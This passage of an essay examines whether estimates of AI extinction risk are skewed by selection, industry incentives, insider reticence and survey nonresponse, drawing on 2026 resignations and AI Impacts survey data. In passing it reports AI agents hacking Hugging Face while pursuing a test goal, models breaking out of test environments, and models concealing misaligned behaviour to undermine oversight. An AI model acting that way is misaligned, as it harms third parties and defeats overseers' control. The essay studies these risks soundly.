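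The result also depends on which average of the population is closer to the truth. The median guess in the model is 1%, but the mean is about 8%, even with guesses above 100% lowered to 100%, because a few very high guesses pull it up. If the mean were the true risk, the joiners' median would be about twice the true risk, and everyone else's would be about a sixteenth of it. A sceptic who uses this model therefore needs a reason to trust the typical member of the public, or the typical AI researcher, on a question that few of them have studied.

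### Who is left for comparison

When worried people join the safety field, they also leave the groups it is compared with. In the model, this halves the median estimate among everyone else, from 1% to 0.5%. The joiners' median of 15% is then 30 times the comparison group's, but only 15 times the true risk of 1%. Attributing the whole gap to the joiners would overstate their error by a factor of two.

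Superforecasters are one such comparison group. A generalist forecaster who came to believe that AI was likely to kill everyone might well have become an AI safety researcher, so the superforecasters' median may be low partly because some of the worried ones have left. This effect should be tiny for AI researchers as a whole, because safety researchers are a small share of them and their leaving hardly changes the median. It could be larger among forecasters, who are few and whose community, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, is closely tied to people worried about existential risk.

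Published estimates also come mostly from people who work on existential risk, because they care enough to think about the number and write it down. People who find the idea of extinction by AI fanciful rarely work out a probability for it, and if pressed for one, they might give quite different answers on different days.

Readers add another selection effect when they, sensibly, listen most to people who have shown that they can reason carefully about strange futures. Someone who looked into AI risk briefly, and judged that the danger was tiny or that nobody could do anything about it, had little reason to spend years demonstrating this skill. Such people may have excellent judgement but have gone to work on something else. Gowers had long worried more about climate change and had thought much less about AI. He decided to think seriously about AI only when he agreed to join the panel.

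The sceptics who publish are also self-selected. The two writers of Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They say they have no special knowledge of AI. Their experience may help them recognise an inflated fear, but it may also make them quick to see another. Still, they and Vermeer published arguments without giving a probability, and a collection of published probabilities will tend to leave out sceptics who reject making such estimates.

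### Careers in worrying

Some sceptics go beyond the selection argument and say that safety researchers have a motive to keep their estimates high, because their salaries, grants and standing depend on other people believing that the danger is serious.

The usual reply is that AI safety was a poor choice for anyone who wanted to be rich or famous. For years the field was obscure, and many of its researchers could have earned more by building AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives examples of people who accepted large losses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic.

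Sceptics can answer that the rewards have changed. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups for people who speak out against AI companies, though it accepts that these rewards do not invalidate their warnings. A researcher who took a pay cut out of conviction ten years ago may also find it hard to conclude now that the danger was imaginary, because their colleagues and friends work in the field and their reputation depends on it.

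However, these rewards do not favour the highest possible number. A donor who thought catastrophe was 99% certain would have almost as little reason to fund safety research as one who thought it impossible. If money shapes the estimates, it should favour a risk high enough to alarm donors but low enough to leave them some hope. Incentives could also just as easily explain low estimates, since AI developers profit when people believe their products are safe. A sceptic would need evidence that incentives have moved anyone's estimate, such as estimates that changed when people changed jobs.

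Alexander mainly argues against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote themselves. He notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was working outside the technology industry. This is good evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere, but it also fits the selection argument, because he was worried before he founded his company, as the threshold model would predict.

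Others at AI companies share Amodei's concern. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the aim of developing AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and they attracted many employees who had the same aim, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* So selection for worry may affect estimates from people at these companies as well as from safety researchers elsewhere. Some safety researchers would object that they became worried by studying the subject, in which case their expertise led to their concern rather than the other way around.

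### Which arguments people hear

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that people seek out and spread arguments for danger more than arguments against it. Safety researchers are expected to look for ways AI could go wrong, and finding a new one is worth a publication. Hardly anyone has the job of looking for reasons AI will not kill everyone, and people who think of such reasons may not write them down.

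Hearing more of the arguments for danger than of those against it can mislead a careful reader, even if every argument is sound. Suppose there are ten independent arguments on each side, and each argument for danger doubles the odds of catastrophe while each argument against halves them. Someone who heard all twenty would end up with the estimate they started with. But for a reader who heard eight arguments for danger and three against, the five extra doublings would multiply the odds by 2^5, or 32. If that reader started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the odds would rise to 32 to 99, or about 24%.

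Events in 2026 offer some evidence about which AI stories spread. In July, hundreds of AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the summer's hacks got orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's resignation and his prediction that AI could kill everyone. They explain that hacks are in the news every day, while extinction is a visceral idea. They also say the safety community was eager to talk to journalists once there was a newsworthy event. So many of its members spoke up at once that some observers suspected a coordinated campaign, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it was one.

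The comparison is based on an impression rather than a count of articles. It also compares predictions of extinction with reports of hacking, so it does not test whether arguments for extinction spread faster than arguments against it. But it does suggest that public attention is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, since the hacks had happened.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball takes the argument about how the idea spreads much further, describing the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story that the AI industry has imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the number of worried people outside the industry. Alexander cites Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI methods, turned to activism in 2023, and was not affiliated with a major AI company. Companies may help spread the idea, but they are not its only source.

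Defenders of high estimates can reply that an argument's origin does not determine whether it is sound. If a worried researcher describes a way for an AI system to escape human control, other people can examine each step. Selection is a reason to give less weight to how many arguments one side has and how many people they have convinced, but it is a much weaker objection to a particular argument that readers can check.

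Checking has limits, though. A reader who examines the eight arguments for danger and finds them all sound still hasn't heard the seven missing arguments against it. Some of the premises also concern systems that nobody has built. Carlsmith, for example, gives a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to make than dangerous ones. A reader can follow his reasons and reject any bad ones, but no experiment can yet show whether 40% is closer to the truth than 10% or 80%.

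## The case that industry incentives and reticence make the numbers too low

People who build AI have reasons to sound calmer in public than they are. Their employers need customers, investors and the goodwill of governments, and talk of extinction can put all three at risk. If many people at AI companies hold back for this reason, the published estimates are lower than what some of the best-informed people believe.

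### The testimony of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports.

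Several colleagues agreed with him. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", speaking for himself and not the company (Fortune, 2026). Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet (quoted in Common Dreams).

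These replies are good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weaker evidence of reticence, because Coxon named no one and gave no example of a private estimate that was higher than the same person's public one. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports, for example, that Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%. That range is already high, even if he is softening his private view.

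Not everyone in the industry seems to be hiding fear. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that most people at the leading companies remained confident of steering the technology without damage to society. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI researchers off the record, which should reduce any pressure on them to sound calm. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Sun, writes only that "some" of these researchers think their technology might kill everyone.

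Coxon had little to gain financially from his warning. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and strict regulation could make the OpenAI shares he still holds less valuable. He also does not seem to have wanted only to damage his former employer. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and that he did not believe it was currently cutting corners on safety.

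Palisade Research, a non-profit, later published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a republished Reuters story.

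These interviewees are self-selected too. Palisade says it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety team members are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, so less worried employees may not have wanted to take part. The interviews show that some insiders hold very high estimates, but not how many do.

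The public replies to Coxon were not independent of one another either. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it, whether or not it is true. A cascade could make people appear to agree when they don't. It could also make it safe for people who had long been worried to say so, in which case it was their earlier silence that was misleading.

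A letter from July 2026 is easier to interpret because it came before Coxon's post. In it, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The number of signatures suggests that concern was not especially hard to voice by then. But someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could have signed as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

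### Contracts, whistleblowing and silence

Employees who spoke out used to face a clearer penalty. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares by refusing. The company backed down only after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signatories feared were not illegal.

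Legal protection for employees who report AI risks is still patchy. California's SB 53 covers reports of a safety risk only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to fast-track his bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

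Even the federal bill might do little for people who want to publish an estimate. If an employee says that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a court might not find that specific enough, because it is an opinion about systems that do not yet exist. An employee who reports that a model can break out of its test environment, by contrast, is describing a specific danger.

Contracts and fear of dismissal usually silence people rather than make them announce a lower number, so the effect on the published average depends on who stays silent. Suppose that five employees put the risk at 20% and five put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If four of the worried employees say nothing, the published average falls to 5%. If four of the unworried employees say nothing because the subject doesn't interest them, the average rises to 17%. Pressure from employers should mostly silence the worried, but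 the same company can also have unworried employees who, as the sceptics argue, don't bother to work out a number.

Some people have felt the pressure strongly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that coworkers who see it may decide not to object themselves. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton all backed Coxon publicly while working at Anthropic, so the pressure there can't be overwhelming, at least for safety researchers.

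### The least worried developer

Even if everyone spoke candidly, the people who build advanced AI might be unusually optimistic about its dangers, because pessimists would decline to build it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, using a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Since one member is enough, the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable estimate. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to act by mistake.

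Suppose that five AI developers independently estimate the risk of a project. Each is as likely to guess too high as too low, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, as in the threshold model of the safety field. On average, the lowest of five draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard deviations below the middle:

lowest estimate ≈ true risk × 10^(−1.16) ≈ true risk × 0.07

The lowest estimate among developers is typically about one fifteenth of the true risk. If the true risk is 10%, the least worried developer thinks it is about 0.7%, and that developer is the most likely to proceed.

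Now suppose that each developer would proceed only if it put the risk below 1%. One developer acting alone would make that mistake 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes it is

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58, or 58%

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should defer to one another to some extent, for example by following a majority vote. If the five developers went ahead only when at least three of them put the risk below 1%, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 3%.

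Real developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, as Coxon's career illustrates, so their estimates are not independent. If half of the variance in their errors were shared, the lowest estimate would typically be about one seventh of the true risk. A narrower spread also weakens the effect. If the estimates were independent and had a standard deviation of a factor of three, the lowest would be more than a quarter of the true risk.

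A bigger difficulty is that developers have reasons to proceed besides thinking the risk is low. Marks says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon's thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, describes Anthropic staff who understand the stakes but feel they must build the technology themselves because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Sun told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that many people in the industry think somebody is bound to build superintelligence, and that others will accept the risk for the sake of longer and happier lives. People with these beliefs could put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still work on AI. This may be why so many senior staff at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, have high estimates, which the simple model would not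 predict.

The curse may then apply to how developers judge their own carefulness and their rivals'. Among several developers who all think the technology is dangerous, the one that most overrates its own carefulness, or most underrates its rivals', has the strongest reason to continue. Coxon described to Axios what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Irving similarly told Reuters that the companies overstate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

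The curse lowers the published numbers only if the public hears mainly from developers that went ahead. In the model, the middle estimate of all five developers is as likely to be above the true risk as below it. A regulator could avoid the bias by also asking people who considered building advanced AI and decided against it. However, some of them now work in AI safety, where selection favors people with high estimates.

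### Reticence among climate scientists

Climate scientists have argued for longer about whether experts understate danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen recalled a lawyer asking him to name glaciologists who publicly agreed that seas would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't name any, although researchers had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email. He thought scientific caution and worry about funding kept them quiet. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

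In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for the same tendency in published predictions. They compared earlier assessments, mainly by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), with later evidence, and concluded that the assessments had understated key changes more often than they had overstated them. They attributed this more to the norms of science than to pressure from employers. Scientists value restraint and dispassion, so they may demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one.

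Sea-level projections illustrate both their case and its limits, since someone who knows that colleagues are holding back can easily overcorrect. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out possible rapid changes in ice flow because it could not model them well. By 2021 the panel had moved in Hansen's direction, with a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. But Hansen had also offered an example in which ice loss doubled every decade, raising the sea by about five metres this century, and the 2021 range is much closer to the 2007 range than to that.

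Other climate predictions don't show the same tendency. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten were consistent with observations, or 14 after allowing for differences between the assumed and actual levels of emissions and other influences on the climate. The paper found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming. The IPCC has also overstated a risk, saying in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it later withdrew. Brysse and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends partly on which predictions one counts.

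The precedent also fits some AI estimates better than others. The IPCC writes by committee, and governments approve its summaries line by line, so many people can object to a frightening sentence before it is published, whereas Hubinger posted his estimate on X. If scientific caution lowers the numbers, the effect should be strongest in documents such as the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and weakest in posts by individuals. Caution may also lead some people to give no number at all. Hinton has said on CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", though he gives estimates himself.

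### Warnings as marketing

Critics of the AI companies think that incentives push the numbers up. They argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which attracts attention and raises the company's valuation. Warnings may also bring regulation that large companies can afford but newcomers can't. A $10 million annual audit is trivial for a company with revenue of $20 billion but ruinous for one with revenue of $20 million.

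Some of the industry's lobbying fits this account. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing of AI models that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports Congressman Sam Liccardo as saying that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. The draft Great American AI Act, from which several current bills come, would override for at least three years state laws on how companies develop models. Large developers might welcome a single set of rules, but AI safety advocates were among the provision's critics.

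But the rules would fall mainly on the companies that issue the warnings. The FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that deals with catastrophic risk, would require companies training the most capable systems to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. The bill could hold back a newcomer trying to train a frontier model, but it would put little burden on most small AI businesses.

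Alarm can also harm a company far more than an audit would, so a company that frightened the public merely to sell software would be taking a considerable risk with its business. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from public access, though it lifted the controls by the end of the month. In September, 68% of likely voters said in a Data for Progress poll that they would support a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

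However, exaggeration can happen without anyone lying. A company could benefit from warnings by hiring sincerely worried people and letting them speak. Each estimate would be honest, but the public would hear too many high ones. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's witnesses, acknowledged this problem when she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

### Telling reticence from exaggeration

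The two accounts lead to different expectations about how people behave when their audience or their incentives change.

| Evidence | If insiders understate the danger | If companies exaggerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Private statements | People sound more worried in private | People sound less worried in private |
| Resignations | Estimates rise once people have left | Former staff dismiss the warnings as hype |
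| Investor filings | Filings are more alarming than interviews | Filings are less alarming than interviews |
| Lobbying | Companies play down the danger to lawmakers | Companies seek rules that hurt rivals more than themselves |

Private statements are the best evidence of whether insiders understate their fears in public or exaggerate them for publicity, and the available ones suggest understatement. Coxon says that senior people express more fear in private, and Axios reporters who had talked for months with dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic found them "increasingly spooked". But a conversation with a journalist is not entirely private, and a company seeking publicity would want its staff to sound frightened there too. Internal messages not meant for outsiders would be better evidence.

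The best-known resignations also fit the reticence explanation better than the marketing one. Hinton, Leike, Coxon and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, all warned of the dangers when they no longer had an employer to promote. But an employee who left because the warnings seemed overblown would probably not make the news. Comparing what the same people said before and after leaving, including those who left quietly, would be more informative. Alarmed people also join AI companies. In the week that Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and warned that if superintelligence were built without better alignment methods, humanity would permanently lose control of it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

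A company's risk warnings to investors are only weak evidence that it is sincere about those risks. In documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its models could conceal misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). But investors can sue a company that fails to disclose an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to list even remote ones. If Anthropic had warned the public of such dangers but left them out of its filing, that would have been strong evidence of exaggeration.

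Most of the lobbying fits both accounts, because a worried company and a cynical one could both ask for mandatory audits. A company's willingness to accept a disadvantage that its rivals do not share would be better evidence of real concern. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI temporarily paused training a powerful model after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but after such an incident the company also had its reputation to protect. The July letter called for a slowdown that would affect the signatories' own employers, but a slowdown that applied to everyone could also preserve the leading companies' advantage.

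A survey could measure reticence by asking employees for an anonymous estimate and comparing it with what they have said in public. Someone who says 10% in public but 25% anonymously is holding back, whereas an anonymous answer of 2% would mean they are exaggerating in public. The survey would need to separate executives from researchers, since executives speak for their companies and may soften or inflate their estimates for reasons that researchers don't share. It would also need to include employees who have never said anything in public, because they may have stayed silent out of either fear or indifference.

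## Whether surveys of AI researchers over-represent the worried

An anonymous survey avoids some of the problems with public statements. Respondents don't have to please an employer or an audience, and people who would never post an estimate online may fill in a questionnaire if someone pays them. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known surveys of this kind. Since 2016 it has conducted four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Most of the people it invites do not reply. In 2023, researchers who responded gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome. If worried researchers are more likely to reply than unworried ones, that figure is too high for AI researchers as a whole.

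### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023 they received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), that count includes anyone who answered at least one question, but 95% of respondents finished the survey.

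The team tried to attract people with no special interest in AI risk. It tested a $50 reward on a small group and, after finding that this substantially raised the response rate, offered it to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent several reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. A recipient who recognised the names or followed the links could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

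Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What causes the outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

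Only 655 people answered the 100-year question because the other 2,000 or so saw a different version of it. Readers sometimes conclude that those people skipped the question, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to critics of the method, reports that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions.

### How far nonresponse could move the numbers

Statisticians often write nonresponse bias in terms of each invited person's probability of responding:

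bias of the respondents' average ≈ Cov(response probability, answer) / average response probability

The covariance, Cov, measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if people with higher estimates are more likely to respond, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if people's estimates are unrelated to their likelihood of responding. Knowing that the response rate is 15% gives us the denominator, but not the size or sign of the covariance.

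In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Take 40% as a round figure, and suppose that people who hold this view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Dividing their share by three removes the over-representation:

(0.40 / 3) / (0.40 / 3 + 0.60) ≈ 0.18, or 18%

So only 18% of the people invited would hold the view. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 33% of them would have responded, compared with 11% of everyone else. The covariance formula gives the same result. For a yes-or-no answer, the covariance is the share of people who say yes, times the share who say no, times the difference between their response rates:

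0.18 × 0.82 × (0.33 − 0.11) / 0.15 ≈ 0.22

That is 22 percentage points, the gap between the true 18% and the observed 40%. Selection could also work the other way.

| Response probability of people who give at least 10%, compared with everyone else | Their true share of the people invited |
|---|---|
| Three times as high | 18% |
| 1.4 times as high | 32% |
| The same | 40% |
| One third as high | 67% |

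These shares depend only on the ratio, so they would be the same if 5% of people had responded instead of 15%. But the response rate limits how lopsided the ratio can be. If 15% respond and 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, those worried respondents make up 6% of everyone invited. The true share is therefore 6% if no nonrespondent holds the same view, and 91% if all of them do. If 80% had responded, the limits would have been 32% and 52%.

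Neither 6% nor 91% is believable, and the true figure depends on how strongly people's views affect their willingness to respond. Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko studied a related effect in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004). They invited people with a likely interest in a subject, such as teachers in the case of education, to take surveys on that subject or on others. The odds of taking part were roughly 40% higher when the survey was on the subject of likely interest. At low response rates, that makes people about 1.4 times as likely to respond. The same effect among worried researchers would reduce the 40% in the example to about 32%.

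This is only a rough guide to the AI surveys. People in that experiment knew the topic when they decided whether to take part, whereas AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, which should weaken the effect. Selection can be much stronger when people know the subject in advance, as they did at the Harvard book event. People interested in AI are also not necessarily worried about it. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect powerful AI soon and either fear it or look forward to it.

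If worried researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as others, that would be just about enough to change the headline figure. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. At a ratio of 1.4, people with this view would make up about half of everyone invited. At any higher ratio, the median would fall below 5%.

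Selection would have to be much stronger for the true median to be 1%. On the most general of the three extinction questions, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, probably from about 1% to about 20%. If so, no more than three-quarters of respondents gave an answer above 1%. People with answers above 1% would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the rest for the median of everyone invited to be 1%. Correcting for an ordinary amount of selection could therefore lower the median from 5% to 2% or 3%, but could hardly lower it to 0.01%.

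### Evidence about the people who did not reply

Few unconcerned researchers seem to have opened the survey, seen questions about extinction and left in annoyance. AI Impacts says that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who did start answering, an average of 96% answered each ordinary question they saw.

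These figures imply that about 500 people looked at the questions and left, while roughly 15,000 never looked at them. The great majority of nonrespondents therefore made their decision based on the email, which makes it less likely that they stayed away because they objected to the questions. But it also means that the low dropout rate is weak evidence about their views.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia.

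Most of these differences seem to have had little effect on the estimates. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median of 5%, so more responses from industry would probably not have changed the overall median. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad, but only about one in ten of those invited were women. Even if their average estimate were five percentage points lower than men's, their lower response rate would have raised the overall mean by less than 0.2 points. Under-representing Asia probably lowered the estimates, because respondents who had been undergraduates there gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had been undergraduates in North America and Europe.

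AI Impacts' 2016 survey had also compared the demographics of respondents and nonrespondents. Such comparisons can reveal a bias only if it is correlated with demographics. Two professors of the same sex, age and country, with equally many citations, can disagree about AI risk. If only the worried one replies, respondents and nonrespondents will still match demographically, but the respondents' average estimate will be too high.

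The most direct check is to follow up with people who did not respond. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in an earlier survey of expert opinion, published in 2016. They pressed 28 nonrespondents to reply, and three did, but only about when human-level AI would arrive. Three people would have been far too few to show whether nonrespondents were less worried, even if they had been asked about risk.

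In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts included a link that people could use to explain why they were declining. Only 12 did. Two said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to more immediate problems. Based on these few answers, AI Impacts suggests that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents don't take part because of their opinions, though it thinks the real share is probably lower.

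The median would change little if a tenth of the nonrespondents in 2023 were objectors who would all have answered 0%, and the rest had the same views as the respondents. The objectors would be 8.5% of everyone invited, and including them would move the median down to about the 45th percentile of the original answers. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that percentile is 5%, the same as the original median, because so many people chose that number. The mean would fall from 16.2% to about 15%.

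A similar calculation applies to the most worried respondents. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, a group that should include nearly all the safety researchers. If everyone in that group had given very high estimates, removing them all would again leave the median at about the original 45th percentile, or 5%. The mean could change more. If the group had averaged 50%, removing it would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 12%.

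AI Impacts adds that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little thought. Other answers also suggest that safety campaigners did not dominate the sample. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. About 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% of respondents chose faster progress and 35% chose slower.

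This is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from a small, highly motivated group. A mild response bias across thousands of people is harder to rule out. If researchers who are slightly more worried about the future of AI are also slightly more likely to take a 15-minute survey about it, none of these checks would reveal it, and a ratio of 1.4 is fairly mild.

Varying the payment for responding would be a better test of whether surveys over-represent the worried than another demographic comparison. People who answer for $500 but not for $50 are presumably less interested in the topic, so their estimates would suggest what the remaining nonrespondents think. AI Impacts proposes paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

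The 2023 survey included a small version of this experiment. The team offered $50 to one random group of about 1,000 people and, at first, nothing to another. Comparing the two groups' estimates could reveal only a large bias, because with 150 answers in each group and as much disagreement as in the full survey, chance alone would often make the means differ by several percentage points.

### Objections to the questions

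The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that runs one of the six venues, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because, he said, many of the questions were asked from the point of view of people who fear an existential catastrophe. His refusal is an example of how researchers' opinions can affect whether they respond, though one well-known case cannot show how common this is. Leading questions could also inflate the estimates even if everyone replied.

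AI Impacts replies that the survey is less focused on extinction than its critics think. Half of the respondents answered questions about more everyday risks, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers, before any question mentioned extinction. Most of the questions are about when AI will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song.

The results still give some support to the complaint about wording. Grace and colleagues asked nearly all respondents about catastrophe in two ways. In one, respondents assumed that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. In the other, almost the same people each answered one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment,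 and the means were between 14.4% and 19.4%.

Selection cannot explain this gap, since the respondents were almost all the same. The gap is especially odd because the format with the lower mean told people to assume that very powerful AI would be built, which should, if anything, raise their estimates of catastrophe. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have kept estimates of the worst one low, or a question solely about extinction may have made it seem more likely. Either way, the format changed the mean by at least five percentage points, about as much as a substantial nonresponse bias would, though the medians hardly differed.

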